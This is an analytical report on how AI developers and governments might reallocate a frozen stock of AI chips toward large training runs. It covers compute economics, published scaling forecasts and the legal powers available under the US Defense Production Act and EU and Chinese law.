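Taking chips from experiments loses no revenue at first, but developers need some of those experiments to prepare for the training run. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, point out that a large increase in scale usually requires trial runs to find problems before the main run starts. They suggest this may be part of why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than OpenAI expected. A developer can therefore move most of its research chips to the final run only after that preparation is finished.

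Stopping experiments also delays the methods that later models would use. If methods improve by a factor of *g* a year and all progress stops for 100 days, the next model will need *g*^(100/365) times as much compute to reach the quality it would have had without the pause. That is about 1.35 times as much at threefold progress a year and about 3.1 times as much at sixtyfold. At roughly 32-fold progress, the increase would equal the 2.6-fold gain in the size of the current run.

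Progress wouldn't stop completely during a pause in experiments, because researchers could still analyse earlier results, read competitors' papers and plan new experiments. Methods would also probably improve more slowly while the chip stock is frozen than they have recently. A single pause therefore looks worthwhile if the developer has a large run ready.

Repeated pauses look much worse. Suppose the developer stops its experiments for 100 days every year and methods otherwise improve threefold a year. Its first run is 2.6 times larger than an ordinary one, and its methods have not yet fallen behind. By the start of its fifth annual run, it will have paused four times, and its methods will be behind by a factor of 1.35⁴, or about 3.3. Despite its size, that run would be worse than an ordinary one by a developer that had never stopped experimenting. The longer a freeze lasted, the more a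 developer would lose by taking chips from experiments for its training runs.

Some experiments also reduce the number of chips needed for serving. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. If the whole cut came from efficiency and applied to every paying customer, it would free at most 7% of Anthropic's fleet. That is as many chips as its free users take, at most. The real saving is smaller because part of the cut was in price, but unlike a pause in free service, it takes nothing away from users.

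If a developer's engineers write most of their code with its own models, taking chips from internal use in the first step would slow their work, including their work on the training run. The developer would probably keep some of those chips in internal use, so even 66% may be more than it could release.

For these reasons, a developer might not release chips in order of revenue lost. Anthropic kept most of its compute for research and internal use in the first half of 2026 even while customers waited.

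### Renting chips from other users

A developer could also enlarge its run by renting chips from somebody else. At 2026 prices, renting would cost far less than turning away paying customers.

Suppose the million-chip developer earns as much as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, about $9.0 billion every 100 days. Based on Tom's Hardware's figures, fees to cloud companies, marketing and free access took about 19% of that revenue. Turning away its paying customers for 100 days would free 270,000 H100-equivalents for the run, but the developer would lose $7.3 billion even if it saved all of those costs. Renting that many chips for the same period at $3 an hour each would cost about $1.9 billion. With $7.3 billion, it could rent another million and double its fleet.

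The rent would have to reach about $11 an hour before turning away all paying customers became cheaper than renting chips. Anthropic's fleet was probably larger than a million H100-equivalents during that period, so its break-even price would be lower. But the SpaceX contract cost it at most $5.71 an hour, so there is still a wide gap between the two prices. A developer would first compare the rent with the revenue from its least valuable customers, and might well drop some of them at much lower rents.

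In a freeze, rents would rise as developers competed for the same chips, and the chips would tend to go to the companies that could earn the most from them. This could make AI computing much more concentrated without any government order. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and thinks they are the most likely cause of the tight supply and higher rents of early 2026.

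If the two companies had acquired half of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, their combined fleet would have been about 2.7 times as large. That increase equals seven or eight months of growth in training compute, more than either company could gain by abandoning its paying customers. At $3 an hour, the extra 5 million H100-equivalents would cost about $133 billion a year, or $67 billion for each company if they shared the cost equally. That is about as much as Anthropic's entire revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Rijo gives as $16,956 million, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Rents would almost certainly rise before the companies had acquired that many chips, and half the stock would cost more by late 2026 because the stock had grown a great deal.

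Not every owner would rent out its chips. Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and adverts, which bring in most of its income. Since late 2025 it has also rented chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI, so it would compete with other developers for any that became available. Google could move chips from its cloud customers to its own models as contracts ended. Smaller developers and companies that run freely available models seem more likely to give up their chips, because many of them rent and could not match a large developer's bid when their contracts ended.

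Existing agreements would slow the process down, because a cloud company can't easily take chips from a customer whose contract has years left. Many of the largest agreements are for chips that nobody has made yet. Anthropic's contracts include AMD chips due from 2027, worth more than $20 billion, and TPUs due between 2028 and 2031, worth an estimated $125 to $150 billion. A freeze would leave those orders unfilled, giving the developers with the most chips installed an advantage over those with the most on order.

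A company that paid to gather more of the chips would not necessarily do a larger training run. If it pays high rents, it needs income to cover them, and serving customers provides that income immediately. Anthropic first used its SpaceX chips to raise subscribers' usage limits. A developer with large cash reserves could afford to use rented chips for training, but it would still have to find enough of them in one place or accept the lower efficiency of training across distant sites.

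### The national-project scenario

In two published scenarios, chips are more concentrated and the training run is larger. Both assume that chip production continues, so a freeze would remove much of the growth they describe.

Berg and Ho estimated that if the United States government pooled private computing resources and invested on the scale of the Apollo programme, it could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. The run would use the equivalent of 27 million H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation, with 8-bit arithmetic. At the 16-bit speed used for the developer with a million chips, the equivalent of 27 million H100s would perform about 9 × 10²⁸ operations in that time.

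Most of those chips did not exist when Berg and Ho made their estimate in July 2025. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion after depreciation and assumed purchases of about $230 billion a year for three years. Existing hardware therefore made up about an eighth of the total by value, and a freeze that summer would have prevented the purchase of the rest.

A later freeze would leave a larger stock. If about 50 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2026, as recent growth suggests, and the five large American cloud and internet companies still owned 71% of them, those companies would have about 35 million, more than the 27 million in the scenario. A project could then reach that size without new chips, but only by taking about three-quarters of those companies' chips, including many that served their customers or ran their own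 products.

The scenario's electricity figure would also be too low. Berg and Ho estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, partly because they expected chips to become 40% more energy-efficient each year. At the GB200's power draw, the same computing capacity would need about 22 gigawatts. Chips already in use have power where they are, so the extra demand would matter mainly if the project tried to move them to one site. Connecting the sites would be a more immediate problem, and Berg and Ho did not include those connections in their estimate.

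Consolidating existing chips is the part of the scenario that could still happen under a freeze. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, if it kept using the same share for its largest run, and they consider this equivalent to about a year of progress in scaling. The December 2025 fleet estimates give a similar result. The five leading developers together had about 3.5 times as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI alone, and the whole working stock was about nine times OpenAI's fleet.

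Berg and Ho note that a war over Taiwan might create the political will for such a project and also stop Nvidia from supplying it. In that case, the project's only gain would come from consolidation.

### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

Dean's *Compute Forecast* supports *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems gradually take over AI research. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading developer's share of it to grow 1.5-fold. Together, these would multiply the leader's compute by about 3.4 each year.

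| Assumption about the leading developer | Change in the forecast | In a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips | Grows 2.25-fold a year | Fails |
| Share of world stock | Grows from about 5% in 2024 to 20% in 2027 | Possible, if other users lose chips |
| Share of compute used for training runs | 40% until 2026, then falls to 20% | Possible |
| Share used to serve outside users | Falls from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027 | Possible, but loses revenue |
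| Share used for experiments | Rises from 4% to 35% | Possible |

Dean projected that the leader's compute would grow about 40-fold by December 2027, with a factor of about ten coming from growth in the world's stock and a factor of about four from a larger share of it. If the stock had been frozen at the start of the forecast, the leader's compute could therefore have grown at most about fourfold, a tenth of the projected increase.

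A later freeze would have a smaller effect at first. Dean expected a run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations between April 2026 and March 2027, when the world's stock would average 38 million H100-equivalents. If the stock had stayed at the 18 million he forecast for the end of 2025, and the run had used the same share of it, the run would have been about 9.5 × 10²⁷ operations. A run in late 2027, when he expected a stock of 80 million, would have been less than a quarter of its forecast size. The figure of 9.5 × 10²⁷ is still nearly three times the limit for the million-chip developer, mainly because Dean's run lasts almost a year.

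Dean's forecast of 18 million for the world's chip stock at the end of 2025 was close to Epoch AI's later estimate that roughly 20 million had been sold by then. His figures for how a developer uses its chips seem less accurate. He expected OpenAI to use 30% of its compute to serve outside users in 2025, but its spending suggests a share of about half.

Dean's 2024 split is also hard to reconcile with the spending records. It gives 40% to training runs and only 4% to experiments, whereas OpenAI spent about 7% of its compute on final runs that year and most of the rest on other research. Part of the difference arises because Dean counts training that did not lead directly to a released model. But the training he describes, 100,000 H100s for four months of pre-training and two and a half months of reinforcement learning, would take about 22% of the year's compute, given his estimate that OpenAI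 used 250,000 H100s on average. If the true share was well below 40%, a developer entering a freeze could enlarge its training run by more than his figures imply.

Dean calls his usage figures a best guess, and his figures for 2027 depend on AI systems doing much of the research. In that scenario, the leading developer shifts chips away from both customers and training runs and uses them for experiments, because its AI systems have more research ideas than it has computing power to test. If that happened during a freeze, cutting service to customers could speed up research without producing a larger training run.

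## Whether governments could order chips moved to training

In a freeze, high rents would gradually move chips to the developers that could pay most. A government that wanted one very large run sooner, like the national project Berg and Ho describe, might try to order the move instead. It could give three kinds of order:

- A priority order makes a company serve the government before its other customers. For example, the Pentagon might buy three months of computing on 50,000 of Microsoft's chips, and Microsoft would have to deliver it even if other customers went short.
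- A training order takes particular chips off their present work and assigns them to a named training run.
- A ban forbids a use, such as making entertainment videos, and leaves the owner to decide what to do with the freed chips.

A government could use priority orders alone to obtain a training run if it bought enough computing and found a competent team. A ban is less reliable because the owner may use the freed chips to serve other paying customers.

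### What the Defense Production Act allows

The main American law is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed for the Korean War. Section 101, printed in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president require companies to accept contracts that promote the national defense and to perform them before any others. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.

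Neither power depends on a war or a declared emergency. Congress has broadened the Act's definition of national defense, as Levin (2025) noted in testimony to a House panel, and it now includes energy, space, homeland security and critical infrastructure as well as military production. Training a model for the armed forces would clearly qualify. Training a commercial model to stay ahead of China is more doubtful, but a president could call it a defence programme, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess such claims. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

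The Defense Production Act probably covers computing. Congress added "services" to the Act's allocation power in 1991, and renting out chip time is a service in the ordinary sense of the word. The power also covers materials and facilities, which could include the chips and the data centre. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

The Commerce Department would handle most orders about computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) updated the department's rules, which treat priorities and allocations separately. Priority orders are routine, and the Pentagon places roughly 300,000 a year. A company can refuse a priority order for a service that it performs only for itself and has not sold in the past two years. A developer that had never rented out chips could therefore object to a priority order for raw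 computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could not object on that ground, and neither could SpaceX, which now rents its data centres to rivals.

Allocation orders go further, and *Allocation Actions*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), describes three types. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for future government orders. An allotment limits how much anyone may use for a particular purpose. A directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it, and can "divert the use of materials, services, or facilities from one purpose to another". That wording fits an order to move chips to training almost exactly, and a directive could also ban a particular use of them.

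Several conditions limit these orders:

- Commerce may allocate only if priority orders can't meet the defence need, or would themselves cause severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy.
- It must first write a plan that lists the facilities affected, the share of capacity for each purpose, the start and end dates and the likely effect on civilians.
- It may not ration goods or services at the retail level.
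- It must spread the burden fairly, so that nobody gives up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

The fairness rule is hard to reconcile with the needs of a large training run. Pre-training works best at a single site with similar chips, so the obvious order would take most of one company's best data centre and leave its competitors alone. Taking a tenth of every company's chips would be fairer, but those chips would be of several makes and scattered across the country. The government could try to spread the burden by having the other companies serve some of the displaced customers. Commerce could also amend the rule, because the fairness requirement is in its own regulations, not in Section 101.

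Section 101 lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that meeting the defense need in any other way would cause appreciable hardship. AI chips could easily meet both conditions in a freeze. The limit also covers only materials, so government lawyers might avoid it by describing the order as an allocation of services.

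A company that received an allocation order would have to comply and could not raise its price, which would help the government in a freeze because rents would probably be rising. The Act also protects the company from claims for damages caused by complying. If a cloud company under such an order cut off a hospital's software supplier to make room for a training run, it could use that protection if the supplier sued.

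The power to set priorities under Section 101 excludes contracts of employment, so the president can't use it to make engineers work on a training run. This matters more for a training run than for a shipment of steel, because a run can fail without months of attention from skilled engineers.

### Whether the Act is in force

The Defense Production Act is in force until 11 December 2026, and using it after that would require another extension from Congress. The Act lapsed in October 2025 and took effect again the following month. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the date to 11 December. The president signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional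 Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the Act among the programmes the bill extended.

Congress will probably renew the Defense Production Act, but perhaps late. The previous extension was part of the yearly defence bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes that bill's future as uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts, though existing ones continue, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The protection from damages and the power to arrange voluntary agreements among companies are among the provisions that never expire, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research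 Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

If the Act lapsed, the government would still have some powers. During a lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush relied on older laws to keep military orders moving. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) still cites those laws among the sources of Commerce's authority. One of them, a section of the Selective Service Act, lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over a plant that refuses. But the section concerns plants that can produce articles or materials, and a data centre training a language model does not fit that description well.

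Congress may also narrow the allocation power. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit the president's control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, plus one extension of up to 180 days. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The limit would allow enough time for a 100-day training run, but not for government control of the chip stock throughout a long freeze.

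### Seizure and compensation

The president can't take over the data centres without authority from Congress. In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened weapons production for the Korean War. The companies sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and the Court found that the Constitution did not let the president act alone. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but the government's lawyers had called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

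An allocation order has a better chance in court because Congress authorised allocation. The dispute would be about what counts as allocation. If the government told Amazon to reserve a fifth of a data centre for defence work, a judge would probably call that allocation. If the government took every chip a developer had for four months and put its own people in charge, the developer would argue that it was using the requisition power Congress abolished.

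The Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Four Supreme Court cases about wartime orders suggest who would be paid:

| Case | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Omnia* (1923) | Took all of a steel maker's output, so a customer lost a cheap supply contract | No payment to the customer |
| *International Paper* (1931) | Diverted water power from a paper mill that had a property right to it | Payment to the mill |
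| *Kimball Laundry* (1949) | Ran a laundry for the Army for several years while its customers went elsewhere | Payment could include the lost customers |
| *Central Eureka Mining* (1958) | Closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for other work | No payment to the mines |

The first two cases matter to developers that rent their chips. If the government took computing that Anthropic had rented from Amazon, Anthropic would argue that its contract was like the paper mill's water right, which the Court treated as property, and the government would argue that it was like the steel customer's contract. A lease of a whole building of chips is closer to property than an ordinary cloud account. The gold-mine case suggests that a ban would cost the government the least, since it might owe nothing for merely prohibiting a use.

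The amount of compensation could be as contentious as the right to it. When the government takes property temporarily, courts usually start from the market rent. In the earlier example of a million-chip developer, renting 270,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days cost $1.9 billion, while losing all the paying customers those chips served cost $7.3 billion. Compensation at the market rent would then leave the developer $5.4 billion worse off. The developer could cite the laundry case to claim for customers who never came back, but it would have to prove how many had left because of the order.

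### What earlier orders achieved

Governments have used allocation much less than priority orders. The best recent example of allocation is the 2020 medical-supply orders, which show how quickly a president can act. On 18 March 2020, President Trump declared in an executive order that protective equipment and ventilators met both tests for controlling a civilian market, and he let the health secretary decide how to distribute them nationwide. An order against hoarding followed on 23 March. On 27 March, a third order gave officials more power to finance production and arrange agreements among companies. That same day, Trump told the health secretary to make General Motors accept a contract for ventilators.

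General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with Ventec, a small manufacturer, so the government's order did not create the project, though it may have sped up the negotiations. In April, General Motors agreed to supply 30,000 ventilators for about $489 million, and it made them at an electronics plant in Indiana. The work displaced little other production because the pandemic had closed the company's car factories.

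The government used its allocation power a few days later. From 10 April, customs officers held exports of certain masks and gloves while the Federal Emergency Management Agency decided whether to keep them in the country. The agency soon exempted American manufacturers with regular foreign customers, provided they sold at least 80% of their output at home, so even in a pandemic it avoided breaking many established contracts.

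An order to move AI chips would be just as quick to issue. Trump made the legal findings about scarcity in the order itself, and the order to General Motors came nine days after the first one. But moving chips would be more disruptive. Masks at a port and workers in a closed factory were available, whereas most of the chips in a freeze would be in use, and taking them would interrupt a service or an experiment.

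Wartime control of metals is a closer parallel to a fixed stock of chips because officials had to divide a supply they couldn't quickly increase. Early in the Second World War, American agencies gave top priority to more orders than the steel mills could fill. Officials created still higher ratings, and soon too many orders had those as well. From 1943, under the Controlled Materials Plan, the War Production Board instead estimated the supply of steel, copper and aluminium every three months and gave each agency a share. Agencies divided their shares among contractors, who passed part of what they received to suppliers. The government revived the plan in 1951 under the Defense Production Act.

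Priority orders for computing could break down in the same way. If the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and their contractors together placed priority orders for more chips than existed, a high rating would no longer guarantee access to chips. The government would then have to allot chip-hours directly.

Allotting chips would be harder than allotting steel. Tons of the same kind of steel are largely interchangeable, and a train can carry them to a different factory. An hour on a chip in Indiana can't replace an hour on one in Memphis if a training run needs all its chips on one fast network. The government also knows less about chips than the War Production Board knew about steel. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs and clusters, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Without such reports, officials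 would have to find out who had which chips before they could write the plan that the Commerce Department's rules require.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel the AI developer Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The dispute began in negotiations over a $200 million contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

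The threat concerned access to a finished model and the terms for using it. Nobody proposed moving chips to a training run. A priority order might not have secured that access on the government's terms, because Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on surveillance and weapons were such terms.

Days later, Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might expose military systems to sabotage, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation later that month, when the Pentagon was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a newspaper account quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

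On 27 August, Lin permanently blocked the designation and called it "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. She also noted that calling the company a threat was hard to reconcile with Hegseth's earlier proposal, which would have treated it as essential to national security. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

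Neither ruling decided whether the Act can force a developer to supply or train a model. The episode suggests that officials are willing to threaten to use it that way, and that a company may resist for months in court. The appeals court also accepted that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through how it trained Claude, so a military system might "fail to engage" when needed. This worry would be stronger for a compulsory training run, because the government would have to trust an unwilling developer's staff with every detail of the model.

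### The European Union

The European Union cannot reassign chips in a data centre under either of the two emergency laws that look relevant. The Chips Act of 2023 allows the European Commission to issue priority-rated orders after the member states have declared a semiconductor crisis. These orders bind chip factories with a special legal status, and other chip companies that agreed to accept them in return for public money. A factory must then make the ordered chips before it meets its other obligations. The orders are meant to supply critical sectors such as health, energy and defence.

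A cloud company that only uses chips falls outside this power. The factories the power covers would not help much, because Europe makes almost no leading AI chips. TSMC's plant in Dresden, for example, is designed to make older kinds of chips for cars and industrial equipment.

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which began to apply in May 2026, covers a wider range of companies. In an emergency, the Commission can ask a company to prioritize producing or supplying crisis-relevant goods. The company may decline, but if it accepts, it must put the request first. The law leaves semiconductors largely to the Chips Act, and a request to supply goods is poorly suited to starting a training run.

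National governments in the EU have stronger powers than the EU itself. Under a law revised in 2023, the French government can requisition property and services when a threat endangers the population or activities essential to the life of the nation, and it could plausibly use that power on a French data centre. EU members remain responsible for their own national security, so any order to a data centre would more likely come from the French or German government than from the European Commission.

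The Union can also reassign chips it helps pay for. A joint European body owns part of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and decides who may use its share of the machine. That body could give more time to a single training run without compelling any company. The Commission has so far preferred to add public capacity. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 called for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A freeze would prevent these unless the chips had already arrived.

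### China

China's government has the clearest legal power to give all three orders. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the standing committee of the national legislature decides on a mobilisation and the president announces it. The state can then requisition the facilities, equipment and sites that companies use for production and services, with compensation for direct losses. It can also control whole industries, including telecommunications and information networks, and data centres easily fit both descriptions.

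China's legal threshold for mobilisation is not very high. A 2020 revision of the National Defence Law added threats to the country's "development interests" to the reasons for mobilising, and leaders could claim that falling behind in AI was such a threat. But China has never ordered a mobilisation under its 2010 National Defence Mobilisation Law, and doing so for a training run would alarm other countries.

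Officials can often get what they want without issuing an order. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. After persistent technical problems, the company went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for serving. This is probably the closest documented case of a government influencing which chips a leading developer used for a particular run, though the technical problems limited that influence.

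Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and that some unfinished projects had to remove foreign ones. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the same month that officials were intervening in how SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, divided its scarce output, and were giving priority to Huawei. Both reports rely on unnamed sources and concern which chips companies buy or receive. Neither shows the state moving chips from serving users to enlarge a training run.

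| Legal power | Serve the government first | Move chips to a named run | Forbid a use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act | Yes, routine | Probably, by directive | Probably, by directive |
| US Selective Service Act | Goods for the armed forces | No | No |
| EU Chips Act | Chip factories only | No | No |
| EU emergency regulation | Goods, if the company agrees | No | No |
| French requisition law | Yes, under serious threat | Possibly | Possibly |
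| Chinese mobilisation law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Would a government force the move?

The best reason to expect governments to force companies to combine their chips is that the companies won't do it voluntarily. OpenAI has little reason to hand its data centres to Anthropic for four months, even if one joint training run would be better for the country than two smaller ones. A government that believed a rival state was about to pull ahead could decide that waiting for the companies to reach a deal was too dangerous. If China consolidated its chips first, American officials would come under pressure to do the same.

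Companies might also prefer an order to a request. A cloud company that voluntarily broke contracts with thousands of customers would face lawsuits and lose their trust. If an order under the Defense Production Act forced it to break them, it could claim protection from damages and blame the government.

Still, the government could get much of the same computing by renting chips. Renting a million H100-equivalents for 100 days at $3 an hour each would cost $7.2 billion, or about 0.7% of the $1.1 trillion in discretionary defence spending that, according to Legal 500, the administration requested for the 2027 fiscal year. Even at $11 an hour, the price at which the developer in the earlier example would have done better to turn away its customers, the cost would be about $26 billion. Congress would have to provide the money, and rents might rise much further if the government bid for so many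 chips at once. But the government would have to pay for most of the computing under a priority order too.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the Pentagon to seek agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing in a national emergency. Such agreements settle the price and terms in advance, and companies can design their services so that an interruption does less harm. They would work like priority orders that the companies had consented to, and would give the Pentagon computing for its own use.

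The government's recent uses of the Act have also been fairly gentle. In June 2026, Trump used it to let arms makers form voluntary agreements about munitions shortages (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial policy, said the government wanted the companies' "collective wisdom". In October, the administration turned to the Act's funding to increase fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A voluntary agreement among AI developers could cover a joint training run, and the Act gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defence against competition lawsuits.

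A forced training run would also hurt the government. Claude was deeply embedded in military systems by March 2026, and many civilian agencies and contractors use commercial models too. An order that took chips from a developer's paying customers might leave some of these government users waiting. Officials could exempt them, but each exemption would make the run smaller, and private customers such as hospitals and banks would ask for exemptions too.

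The Pentagon takes a harder line when a company refuses. After the September ruling, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". A government with this attitude could well resort to orders if a developer turned down a contract in a crisis. It would probably start with a priority order, because Commerce's rules generally require one before allocation and because the government could pay a willing competitor to do the training.

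A training order therefore seems likely only if officials believe that a single training run is urgent, payment doesn't secure enough chips, and some owner of a large, suitable site refuses to cooperate. A war over Taiwan could produce all three conditions at once. If an earthquake, rather than a war, stopped chip production, officials would be much less likely to consider a single run urgent.

### Orders that would favour users

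Governments could use the same powers to keep chips serving users. In January 2001, American officials used the Defense Production Act to prevent homes and businesses from losing natural gas. They made suppliers keep selling gas to PG&E, a Californian utility, even though the suppliers feared it would not pay. If hospitals or power companies came to depend on AI models, an administration could order developers to serve them first, and the chips used to do so would be unavailable for training.

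China and the EU both want AI to be used more widely. In August 2025, China's State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy, published that October, urged European companies and public bodies to use more AI. Neither document discusses a freeze, but a government with such goals would have reason to object if a developer closed its service for months to train a model.

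A government might also restrict large training runs because it thought them dangerous. In the United States, a directive could forbid the use of certain data centres for training above a set size, if the president found that this promoted the national defense. Developers would surely challenge the directive, since this would be an unusual reading of a law about production. In Europe, the AI Act lets the Commission restrict a general-purpose model that poses serious risks or withdraw it from the market. That power applies to finished models, so the Commission could make a training run less profitable but could not take chips away from it.
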